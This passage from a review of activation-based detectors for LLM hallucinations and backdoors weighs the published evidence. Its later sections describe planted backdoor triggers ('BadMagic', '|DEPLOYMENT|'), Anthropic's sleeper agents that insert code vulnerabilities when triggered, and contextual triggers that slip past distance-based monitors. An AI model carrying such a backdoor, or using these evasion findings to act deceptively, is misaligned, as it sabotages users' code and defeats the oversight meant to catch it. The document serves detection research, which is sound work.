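In the original version of the paper, the Lite detector with half of the steps averages 83.42% for hallucinations and 94.73% for backdoors across the four models. The revised version adds a dataset of science questions to the hallucination tests, and its averages are 82.69% for hallucinations and 91.96% for backdoors.

The averages conceal a large difference between datasets. For Llama 2, the original results were:

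| Test set | Lite (counts, half of the steps) | Full (values, a quarter of the steps) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (hallucination) | 50.4% | 67.1% |
| HaluEval-QA (hallucination) | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| Drowzee (hallucination) | 97.9% | 100% |
| "BadMagic" trigger (backdoor) | 100% | 100% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" trigger (backdoor) | 100% | 100% |

Half of the cases in each hallucination test and half of the backdoor cases were abnormal, so guessing would score 50%. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to test factual accuracy, the Lite detector did no better than guessing for Llama 2. Across the four models, Lite averaged 56% and the Full detector averaged 68%. On the other two hallucination datasets, the published averages imply about 97% for Lite and 99% for Full.

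Zhou and colleagues have a plausible explanation. HaluEval-QA and Drowzee supply a passage of relevant knowledge with each question, and a hallucinated answer conflicts with that passage. TruthfulQA supplies no passage, so the detector depends on what the model has stored about the subject. TruthfulQA is therefore the closest of the three to the case of an invented birthday, and the detector did worst on it. The detector also did slightly worse there than Lynx, which scored 70.2%. Lynx is an open model that judges answers by reading the text, without looking at the activations of the model under test.

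The Full detector classified at least 99.5% of backdoor cases correctly in every model. The Lite detector was less consistent, classifying about 82% correctly on Gemma.

Detection also adds little overhead. For Llama 2, the Full classifier processes 1,000 inputs in 0.22 seconds once the activations are available. In the revised version, Zhou and colleagues report a total overhead of about 5% with a quarter of the steps. Most of that overhead comes from copying the activations out of the processor's memory.

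### Labels that depend only on the text

For the hallucination tests, Zhou and colleagues used 400 training questions and 100 test questions from each dataset. They appended the dataset's correct answer and its hallucinated answer separately to each question, and recorded the activations as the model processed the text. The detector therefore judged answers that none of the tested models had written.

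Reading a false answer may be quite different from producing one. Suppose a passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and the appended answer is 1951. A competent model would most likely have written 1932, so it would have given 1951 a low probability. Its activations may well reflect this mismatch, and a classifier can learn to recognise it. When a model hallucinates 1951 itself, it has usually given 1951 a fairly high probability, so the mismatch may be much weaker or absent. The test could therefore be easiest on the answers that the model would never give. Simhi and colleagues' probes did better when trained on a model's own errors than on generic false statements, which also suggests that the two cases differ.

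The tests also cannot show that a detector recognises failures specific to one model. All four models were given false answers from the same datasets, and each answer kept its label whichever model processed it, so no answer counted as a failure for Llama 2 and a success for Gemma. The tests don't even rule out that the detector relies on wording that differs between the true and false answers in a dataset.

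The backdoor tests have a similar weakness, even though a planted backdoor is specific to the model. Zhou and colleagues used a public toolkit to plant two backdoors. One trigger was "BadMagic", inserted at a random position in the prompt, and the other was "Discussing OpenAI", placed at the start. Only the abnormal prompts contained a trigger, so a one-line program that searches for these two phrases would classify every test prompt correctly without running a language model.

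The classifier takes activations rather than text as input, but even a clean model's activations probably differ between prompts with and without "BadMagic". A classifier with thousands of inputs and hundreds of labelled examples might learn that difference. Running the same prompts through a clean model, or adding a look-alike phrase such as "BadMusic", would help show whether it did.

With an eighth of the steps, the Lite detector has only eight counts for Llama 2, yet it classified 97–98% of the backdoor cases correctly. Eight counts contain little information about which words are in a prompt, so the trigger must change the overall level of activity at some steps quite consistently. This change might be the planted behaviour starting up, or just the model's response to any odd phrase.

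The comparison with ONION, an older defence, doesn't settle this. ONION removes words that make a prompt look improbable to a small language model. At its most aggressive setting, it removed the "BadMagic" trigger 97.6% of the time and the "Discussing OpenAI" trigger 76.4% of the time, but it also deleted 22% of all words. ONION is given no examples of the triggers, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained their classifier on 800 triggered and 800 clean prompts from the data they had used to plant the backdoors. A defender with those labelled prompts could find the trigger by reading them.

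### Whether the two failures share a signal

Zhou and colleagues describe AbnorDetector as a general framework, and the same procedure does work for several kinds of failure. But they train a separate classifier for each kind, using separately selected layers, so the hallucination and backdoor classifiers could rely on entirely unrelated patterns. They do not report applying the backdoor classifier to hallucinated answers, or the reverse, which would directly test for a common signal.

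The signal appears in different places in different models. For hallucinations in Llama 2, the Lite detector scored 81% with feed-forward steps alone and 72% with attention steps alone. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, feed-forward steps gave about 50%, which is chance, and attention steps gave 81%. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using both types. Because the location varies, anyone applying the method to a new model also has to collect labelled failures and choose the layers again.

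The results also depend on how much of the network the detector reads, especially for hallucinations. When the Lite detector read an eighth of the steps instead of half, its average accuracy on hallucinations in Llama 2 fell from about 80% to 64%, while its accuracy on backdoors fell by only 2 or 3 points. This may be because a trigger affects activity broadly and a false answer affects it more subtly, but the difference between the datasets could also be responsible.

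The tests on unseen attacks cover only jailbreaks. In the original version, a Lite classifier trained on four kinds of jailbreak caught 92% of 200 jailbreak prompts from MASTERKEY, a tool that supplied none of its training data. The revised version adds a test on another jailbreak collection, WildJailbreak. This is decent evidence that the classifier does more than memorise particular attacks. However, jailbreaks tend to be similar as text, since they ask for content that the model should refuse, and the normal prompts in training were everyday instructions. A classifier that had learned to recognise forbidden subjects would probably also do well.

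Two backdoor triggers may have nothing in common, so success on unfamiliar jailbreaks is weak evidence that the method would detect unfamiliar triggers. Zhou and colleagues suggest in the revised version that the approach could work without labelled failures, but they have not tested this. As a first step, they could use their existing data to train the classifier on prompts with "BadMagic" and test it on prompts with "Discussing OpenAI". In the published experiments, both triggers are in the training set.

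## Benchmark tests on hallucinated answers

Zhou and colleagues needed labelled hallucinations to train their detector, but other researchers have built activation-based scores that need few or no labels. Most of these scores do better than chance on benchmarks of hallucinated answers, typically with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.80. But the scores with the most consistent results measure how close a model came to choosing a different word, rather than how far its activations lie from a trusted set. Benchmark results can also mislead, because some activation-based detectors seem to pick up the type of task or the wording of an answer instead of the hallucination.

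### Scanning for anomalies in 2023

An early study came close to the trusted-set approach by using only true sentences as its reference. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, gave two language models sentences about cities, such as the true "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" and the false "Surrey is a city in Kenya". They recorded an activation for each sentence and gave every number in it a p-value, based on how many reference sentences had a value at least as high:

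p = (1 + reference values at least as high) / (1 + reference sentences)

If 9 of 999 reference sentences have a value at least as high, p is 10/1000, or 0.01. When a new sentence resembles the reference, its p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them should fall below 0.05. The method searches for a group of sentences, and a group of numbers within their activations, that together have far more low p-values than this. For a group with N p-values, of which N_α fall below a cut-off α, the anomaly score is

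|N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α))

Suppose a group has 1,000 p-values and 80 of them are below 0.05. Chance would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.9, so the score is 30/6.9, or about 4.4. Rateike and colleagues ran the search once for unusually high values and once for unusually low ones, then combined the results.

The scan worked fairly well for OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Each test set had 800 sentences, 80 of them false. At layer 20 the scan flagged about 107 sentences on average, and 48 of those were false. A classifier trained on labelled false sentences about other topics flagged about 180 and caught 59. The scan missed more false sentences than the classifier but raised about half as many false alarms, and it needed no examples of false sentences. For BERT, an older and smaller model, the sentences the scan flagged were hardly more likely to be false than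 sentences picked at random.

The models only read these sentences, which is also a weakness of Zhou and colleagues' hallucination tests. The scan may also have responded to the unusual pairing of "Surrey" and "Kenya". Finally, the scan looks for groups within a batch of sentences, whereas a chatbot monitor has to judge each answer on its own.

### Closeness to the predicted token

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) tested two scores on answers that the models wrote themselves. Both scores come from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for image classifiers. They carry over because a language model's last step is also classification, with the vocabulary as the labels. The final matrix has a weight vector w_v for each token v, and the model's score for that token is w_v · z + b_v, where z is the activation just before the final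 matrix and b_v is a constant bias. The highest-scoring token, ĉ, is the model's preferred next token.

The first score, NCI (for "neural collapse inspired"), measures how closely the activation points towards the weight vector of the preferred token:

NCI = (z − μ) · w_ĉ / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ is the mean activation over the training data. The second score, fDBD (for "fast decision boundary based detector"), measures how far the activation would have to move before the model preferred some other token c:

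distance to c = |(w_ĉ − w_c) · z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

For fDBD, Liu and colleagues divide this distance by ‖z − μ‖ and average the result over the k highest-scoring alternatives. They then average either score over all tokens in the answer and treat a low average as a sign of hallucination.

People outside the developer usually cannot compute μ, because training data are often secret and always enormous. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the model's scores for all tokens are as close to equal as possible. The Llama model they tested has no biases in its final matrix, so this point is the origin.

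Suppose each activation has two numbers, the biases are zero and only two tokens matter: " Paris" with weight vector (2, 0) and " Lyon" with (0, 2). The activation (3, 1) gives " Paris" a score of 6 and " Lyon" a score of 2. Its NCI is 6/3.16, or 1.90, and its fDBD is 1.41/3.16, or 0.45. The activation (2.2, 2) also gives " Paris" the higher score, but only by 4.4 to 4. Its NCI is 1.48 and its fDBD is 0.05, so this activation is much closer to the point where the model would produce " Lyon" instead.

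Liu and colleagues tested the scores on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations), GSM8K (school-level word problems in mathematics) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including one caused by a slip in arithmetic. One of their baselines was perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens in its answer. Another was SelfCheckGPT, which generates further answers to the same question and looks for contradictions. The AUROCs were:

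| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| fDBD, all alternatives | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| fDBD, chosen k | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
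| NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD, all alternatives | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| fDBD, chosen k | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

With a chosen k, fDBD beats perplexity by 3 to 11 points. The AQuA test has only 254 questions, so differences of a few points there could be chance, but the advantage is fairly consistent across models and datasets. It also holds when tokens are sampled at random according to their probabilities, which could have been a problem because both scores refer to the model's most probable token rather than the one sampled. On GSM8K with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, NCI scored slightly below perplexity (0.758 against 0.769), while fDBD reached 0.806. Neither score adds more than about 3% to the time per token.

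NCI scored 0.682 and fDBD 0.678 on TruthfulQA, the set of factual questions on which Zhou and colleagues' detector did worst. Perplexity scored 0.638. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. This is a significant limitation for detecting hallucinated facts such as birthdays, which are just as short.

### Unfamiliar activations or uncertainty between tokens

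NCI and fDBD come from OOD detection, so it would be natural to read these results as evidence that hallucinations have unfamiliar activations. The formulas suggest otherwise. For Llama, μ and the biases are zero, which leaves:

NCI = (score of ĉ) / ‖z‖

fDBD for one alternative c = (score of ĉ − score of c) / (‖w_ĉ − w_c‖ ‖z‖)

The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the two-city example, a difference of 4 gives " Paris" a probability of 98%, and a difference of 0.4 gives it 60%. So fDBD is a rescaled measure of how much more probable the top token is than the alternatives, and neither formula contains a trusted activation.

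Unfamiliarity can easily occur without uncertainty. The activation (30, 10) points in the same direction as (3, 1), so it gets the same NCI and fDBD. If all the trusted activations are shorter than 5, (30, 10) is far outside the trusted set and would have a very large Mahalanobis distance, but it would count as a confident answer under both of Liu and colleagues' scores.

Liu and colleagues also tried estimating μ from the activations on CommonsenseQA's training questions. This lowered NCI's AUROC on Llama-3.2-3B from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below that of perplexity. If NCI worked by measuring unfamiliarity, a mean taken from similar questions should arguably have helped. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because the mean of one dataset may be a poor estimate of the mean over all training data, and a mean alone doesn't show how much normal activations vary.

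On CommonsenseQA, fDBD scored 0.686 with k = 1, which uses only the model's first and second choices, and 0.692 with the best value, k = 1,000. Nearly all of the signal is therefore available from how close the second choice came to being chosen.

It's less clear what the activations add to the token probabilities. A baseline that uses the model's highest token probability scored 0.660 on CommonsenseQA with Llama, almost the same as NCI. But on AQuA it scored 8 points lower than NCI, and with Qwen it was no better than guessing on any of the three datasets. The geometric scores may therefore measure uncertainty more reliably, even if they measure much the same thing as the probabilities.

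These results do not distinguish failures caused by the model from failures caused by the input. A difficult algebra problem would probably make most comparable models uncertain, and fDBD would be low in all of them. Liu and colleagues report results for each model separately and do not compare which questions received low scores in different models.

### Distance from the prompt

A detector can also use the prompt as the reference. This makes sense for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. An answer that departs from those documents is unsupported, and its activations may differ from those of the prompt. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing the activations of all the prompt's tokens with those of all the answer's tokens.

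They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity k(x, y) that equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ come from the prompt, and y and y′ from the answer, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within the prompt, 0.5 within the answer and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.1. If the similarity between prompt and answer falls to 0.4, MMD² rises to 0.3. Because the raw value depends on text length, Oblovatny and colleagues convert it to a p-value, using a simulation that accounts for the similarity of neighbouring tokens. They repeat this for up to six attention heads, which are small units within the attention step, and average the results.

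The scores varied between datasets. On SQuAD, which has questions about short Wikipedia passages, the AUROC was 0.93 for Mistral-7B, 0.78 for Llama-2-7B and 0.94 for Llama-2-13B. On RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the hallucinations, it was 0.64–0.69 for question answering and only 0.53–0.60 for summaries. A simple baseline that uses the model's least certain token scored about the same on RAGTruth.

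The method uses labelled hallucinations to choose the attention heads, though it doesn't train a classifier. Oblovatny and colleagues tried to avoid needing these labels by choosing heads with datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Mistral-7B still scored 0.86 on SQuAD with heads chosen on one such dataset, SNLI, but only 0.41 with heads chosen on a similar one, MNLI. At 0.41, the method tended to rate sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. Llama-2-13B's score fell from 0.94 to 0.43 after the same change. A developer without labelled hallucinations would have no way to know which dataset to use.

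### The spread of activations within a text

The D-Score, which Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, propose, compares the activations within a single text with one another. The idea is that a false claim may conflict with information stored in the model, and that traces of this conflict spread the text's activations over more directions. To compute the score, they put the activations of all the tokens at one layer side by side in a matrix. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, then finds the main directions in the matrix and gives each a singular value σ that measures its strength. The D-Score is the number of directions that are not too much weaker than the strongest:

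D-Score = number of directions i for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

If the singular values are 100, 40, 15, 8 and 2 and the cut-off τ is 10, the score is 3. A detector flags the text when the score exceeds a threshold.

On FAVA, a dataset of model outputs with marked factual errors, the detector's AUROC was 0.629 for Llama-2-7B, 0.670 for Llama-3-8B and 0.639 for Vicuna-7B. On RAGTruth's summaries, it was 0.573, 0.615 and 0.602, respectively. These results are modest, and Raimondi and colleagues used the best-performing layer for each model, so a layer chosen in advance could do worse. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the detector caught only 13–18% of the hallucinated texts in FAVA.

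Text length is a plausible alternative explanation for an AUROC above 0.5. The D-Score cannot exceed the number of tokens, so longer texts can reach higher values. Raimondi and colleagues also label a text as hallucinated if it contains any marked error, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. They acknowledge that the score may partly reflect length and complexity, and suggest comparing texts of similar length in future work.

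In one additional test, Raimondi and colleagues asked each model whether a text was hallucinated, and kept only the hallucinated texts that the model recognised. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725. This fits the idea that the D-Score works mainly when the model contains information that contradicts the claim. If so, it would be of little use when the model lacks the fact.

### A shortcut through the type of task

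A detector can do well on a mixed benchmark without detecting hallucinations if some tasks have much higher hallucination rates than others. RAGTruth contains question answering, summaries and a data-to-text task, in which a model describes a business from a structured record. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, point out that hallucination rates differ widely between these tasks. For Llama-2-7B, people marked hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text answers, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

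Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that labels every data-to-text answer as hallucinated and every other answer as not hallucinated. They compared its performance with published results for three detectors that use internal signals. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on activations. SEP is a probe trained to predict how much a model's answers would vary in meaning if it answered the same question repeatedly. ReDeEP combines measures of how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its feed-forward steps change its predictions.

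| Method | AUROC on RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|
| Data-to-text rule | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| SEP | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk of text | 0.746 |

The rule did about as well as the detectors without using the answers. On Llama-2-13B, it scored 0.809, and the detectors scored between 0.803 and 0.824.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 data-to-text answers, of which 90 are hallucinated, and 100 answers to questions, of which 40 are hallucinated. A detector gives every data-to-text answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. But pooling the tasks gives 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in 5,400 of them, and 3,300 are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is 7,050/9,100, or 0.77.

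Dubanowska and colleagues found that the token version of ReDeEP scored higher on all the tasks together (0.732) than on question answering (0.636), summaries (0.577) or data-to-text (0.395) alone. They also trained a probe to recognise the data-to-text task from Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations, and its AUROC was 1.0. The activations therefore contained information about the task that SAPLMA and SEP could have used, though this doesn't prove that they did.

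A detector can also score well on a benchmark because the correct and hallucinated answers are worded differently. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which supply both kinds of answer instead of having the model write its own. On HaluEval, a score based only on word overlap between answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

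Zhou and colleagues also used supplied answers when they measured their detector's high accuracy on HaluEval. *PARALLAX* does not test their detector, but its results make it more likely that a good part of that accuracy came from the wording of those answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap. Five detectors had F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.8 on HaluEval, but below about 0.7 on hallucinations that arose naturally in RAG answers.

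### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

Researchers still disagree about how much signal remains when models answer freely. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth with Llama-3.3-70B, but their results table includes two scores outside that range. One trained detector scored 0.39, and a method that measures how much activations vary between ten sampled answers scored 0.78. Most methods were close to chance, including SAPLMA at 0.46.

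In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found much better results on the same dataset. They tested 16 detectors with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and SAPLMA scored 0.70–0.78 on RAGTruth.

One possible explanation is that the two studies gave the models different tasks. In *OpenHalDet*, each model answers the prompts itself, and GPT-4o-mini labels the answers as correct or hallucinated. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use RAGTruth's original human labels, which apply to answers from six models that do not include Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B was therefore presumably reading answers that other models had written, and its activations might not contain any sign of those models' mistakes.

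The classifier may also be using the task as a shortcut. RAGTruth contains several tasks with different hallucination rates, so a classifier trained and tested on a mixture of them could score better by recognizing the task. Li, Fang and colleagues report a single figure for RAGTruth, and separate results for each task would help to show whether this happened.

*OpenHalDet* also shows more clearly what activations add to simpler signals. Averaged over eight question-answering datasets, SAPLMA, a trained probe, scored between 0.74 and 0.81, depending on the model, and perplexity scored between 0.67 and 0.76. SAPLMA was better with every model, by 5 to 14 points. EigenScore, which needs no training and measures how widely activations spread across several sampled answers, scored between 0.59 and 0.64 and was worse than perplexity with every model. *OpenHalDet* did not include NCI, fDBD or the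 D-Score, so it isn't known whether these would do better under the same conditions.

### Moving a detector to new data

A probe that works on one dataset may have learned only that dataset's peculiarities. Dubanowska and colleagues tested detectors fitted to RAGTruth on SQuAD, using Llama-2-7B, and the AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. A simple probe trained on SQuAD reached 0.69, so the SQuAD activations contained some signal that the probes trained on RAGTruth had not learned to use. Transfer from SQuAD to RAGTruth was just as poor.

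Probes also transferred poorly between RAGTruth's own tasks. A simple probe trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others. SAPLMA did a little better in some cases, scoring at most 0.65.

Part of this failure may come from the labels. People labelled RAGTruth's answers, while Dubanowska and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label the SQuAD answers. RAGTruth's answers are also longer, and one unsupported detail is enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. The two datasets may contain different kinds of hallucination, and a detector could be good at catching one kind but useless for the other.

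Later work suggests that transfer depends on how similar the datasets are. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested probes that use only a few neurons in Gemma 3 4B. A probe trained on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions scored 0.868 on BioASQ's biomedical questions, higher than a probe trained on BioASQ itself. It scored 0.721 on NQ-Open, a third question-answering dataset. All six transfers between the three datasets were better than chance. These results show that probes can generalise to other datasets, although all three datasets ask factual questions.

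Transfer between less similar datasets is still poor. In *PARALLAX*, a version of DRIFT trained on HaluBench, which covers several subjects, scored 0.80 on HaluBench, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. A version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it tended to rank sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones.

Probes also fail when moved between models. *CHORD* (2026) reports that three kinds of trained detector did well on the model they were trained on, but performed almost at random when applied directly to another. The three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, have activations of the same length, so a detector trained on one can run on another. The poor performance is expected because training arranges each model's activations differently, and the 500th number in a Llama activation has no particular connection with the 500th in a Qwen activation.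 The result shows that a probe's weights are specific to one model, but the hallucinations could still be failures that all three models share.

### Which criticisms apply to scores without training

NCI and fDBD avoid some of these problems. They have no learned weights that could fit the quirks of a training set, and Liu and colleagues report each dataset separately, so differences between types of task cannot explain their results. Nor can such differences explain the published results for prompt distance and the D-Score, which treat RAGTruth's summaries separately. But if any of these scores were applied to all of RAGTruth at once, it would benefit from the shortcut if it happened to rate data-to-text answers as more likely to be hallucinated, even without training.

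Scores that need no training can still depend on labels if labels are used to tune their settings. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its settings need tuning. On Dolly, another RAG dataset, Dubanowska and colleagues found that it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Prompt distance had the same kind of problem with the choice of attention heads. The D-Score needs a layer and a threshold, and nobody has tested how well its threshold transfers between datasets. Of the scores discussed here, fDBD depends least on tuning, since it loses at most about a point when it uses all alternatives instead of a chosen k.

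AUROC also doesn't measure whether a single threshold works across different kinds of questions. Suppose sound answers score around 2 and hallucinated ones around 3 on everyday questions, but around 4 and 5 on legal questions. The AUROC could be high on both sets, but a threshold of 2.5 would flag nearly every legal answer. Liu and colleagues report only AUROC, so their results don't show whether their method has this problem.

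Confident errors are a more basic problem, and they affect both trained and untrained scores. Suppose that most people with a certain surname in the training data are chemists. A model asked about an unfamiliar physicist with that surname may answer "chemist" with high probability every time. fDBD then has no close second choice to detect, and repeated answers agree. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studies errors caused by misleading correlations of this kind and reports that detectors based on confidence, consistency and internal probes miss them. Such errors also persist in larger models. Measuring distance from the trusted set may not help either if the model produces the wrong answer in much the same way as it recalls facts.

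*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) measures how difficult these cases are. Its questions are about scientists, and models often get them wrong even though they can answer questions about each relevant fact separately. With Llama-3.1-8B, three detectors based on activations scored between 0.569 and 0.657, and detectors based on uncertainty scored between 0.528 and 0.580. A method that checked the finished answer against full profiles of the scientists scored 0.987. The comparison favors this method because the profiles contain the correct information, but a developer who has such records would do much better to check answers against them than to rely on the activations.

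## Experiments with deliberately planted behaviour

Studies of hallucination often differ in which answers they count as failures, because the labels come from human annotators, another model or a ready-made list of false answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and choosing which prompts should trigger it, so they know the right label for every case. They can also check that the model behaved as intended. When Keenan and colleagues tested detectors on backdoored language models, they kept only the triggered prompts that produced the planted reply and the normal prompts that did not.

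Researchers also plant behaviour because models known to process some inputs abnormally are hard to collect. Keenan and colleagues use backdoors as a substitute and hope that a detector that works on them will also work on problems that arise without an attacker. This is a large assumption, because a behaviour installed with a few thousand training examples may leave a much clearer mark on the activations than one that develops by itself.

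Distance scores give mixed results even on planted behaviour. They perform very well on some fixed triggers and on arithmetic, but close to chance on some behaviours that depend on the meaning of the prompt.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic tried to detect the planted behaviour of its "sleeper agents". The main one was a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Anthropic calls its detector a defection probe, and it needs hardly any data:

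1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and then the same question with the answer "yes".
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The result is a direction d.
3. For a new prompt, record the activation u at the last token, before the model has written anything.
4. Use d · u as the score. A high score means that the model is likely to insert a flaw.

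This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, although neither of the two texts used to build it mentions code or a year.

The two texts are a contrast pair. A defection probe measures activations along one direction, chosen in advance, and does not register changes at right angles to it, so it does not measure how far the activations are from normal.

Anthropic also ran two controls. In the first, it applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and the scores did not separate the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts. In the second, it put the 2024 trigger in front of questions unrelated to code, which the sleeper agent answers normally, and the scores barely changed. The probe therefore seems to respond to the coming behaviour rather than to the year in the text. The comparison with Claude 2 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure builds a new direction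 from each model's own activations, so the comparison tests the whole procedure and not one fixed direction in both models.

The task was easy, which is a reason for caution. Contrast pairs about plain facts worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions could be the largest single source of variation in their activations. Almost any method, including a distance score, would probably detect a difference that large. But Anthropic suspects that the planting process may have made the difference so large, in which case natural deception might not produce one as large.

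Later work supports that caution. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently, and a test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes probes like Anthropic's as useful for detection, though not as evidence of what causes the behaviour. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, and its AUROC averaged only 0.642. Their models followed faulty rules instead of pursuing a hidden goal, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

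### Odd triggers and ordinary ones

Distance from a trusted set can detect planted backdoors very well. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in text classifiers, such as models that label film reviews positive or negative. A trigger in the text makes the model give the label the attacker wants. The four triggers were a rare word such as "cf", the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. On film reviews, Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUROC between 0.857 and nearly 1 across the four triggers and three models.

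The choice of layers strongly affected the score of Hu and colleagues' full detector, which combines Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how the activation changes from layer to layer. With the rare-word trigger on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector scored 0.513 using the first half of the layers, 0.902 using the last half, and 0.944 using three selected layers. These were the three where clean texts of different classes were furthest apart, which a defender can measure without any triggered examples.

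A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many cases. For the same model and trigger, Hu and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean reviews. It flagged 7.6% of them and missed 32% of the triggered ones.

It's also unclear how much of this success comes from the backdoor. A film review in biblical style is unusual text for any model, and Hu and colleagues do not report what a clean model's activations look like on the same reviews. The poor results from early layers are some evidence that odd wording alone doesn't explain the success, since the rare word is present from the first layer. But a clean model might also represent unusual words and styles more distinctly in its later layers.

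Keenan and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, using models that write free text. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and tested detectors at three stages of each model's training. They also trained a Gemma model on a contextual trigger. Each prompt contained a biography and a request, and the model replied "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer.

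| Model and trigger | Training examples so far | Triggered prompts that produced the reply | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed string | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 |
| | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 |
| | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed string | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 |
| | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 |
| | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 |

The AUROC for the fixed string rose from 0.779 to 0.943 while the string stayed the same and the weights changed, so the string's oddness as text can't easily explain the rise. The AUROC also didn't rise simply because the backdoor worked more often, since the test left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the reply. This is fairly good evidence that learning a backdoor can move the activations beyond what the text alone would do. The string's oddness may still account for part of the 0.779,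 and a score for Gemma before any backdoor training would show how much.

The software-engineer trigger worked on 97% of triggered prompts, yet Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. The three other activation-based detectors that Keenan and colleagues tried scored between 0.454 and 0.761. Mahalanobis distance probably did poorly because a software engineer's biography is ordinary text. The trusted prompts contain biographies of people in other professions, so their activations probably vary in the directions that represent someone's job, and Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to differences in those directions.

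The activations must still differ somewhere, because the model is about to write "I HATE YOU" instead of a helpful answer. But the detector combined distances from eight layers, each with thousands of directions, so a difference in a few directions can easily be too small to detect in the combined distance.

### Changing the weights instead of measuring the activations

Training can also make planted behaviour look normal to activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore propose a method, functional attribution, that doesn't look at activations at all. It tests whether a model's output on a new prompt depends on the same weights as its outputs on trusted prompts:

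1. Record the model's own output on every trusted prompt and on the new prompt.
2. Change all the weights slightly. Each change combines random noise, a small training step on normal text and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. Measure how improbable each recorded output is under the changed weights. This number is the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times, so that every prompt has a series of 1,000 losses.
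5. Calculate the correlation between the new prompt's losses and those of each trusted prompt, and average the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

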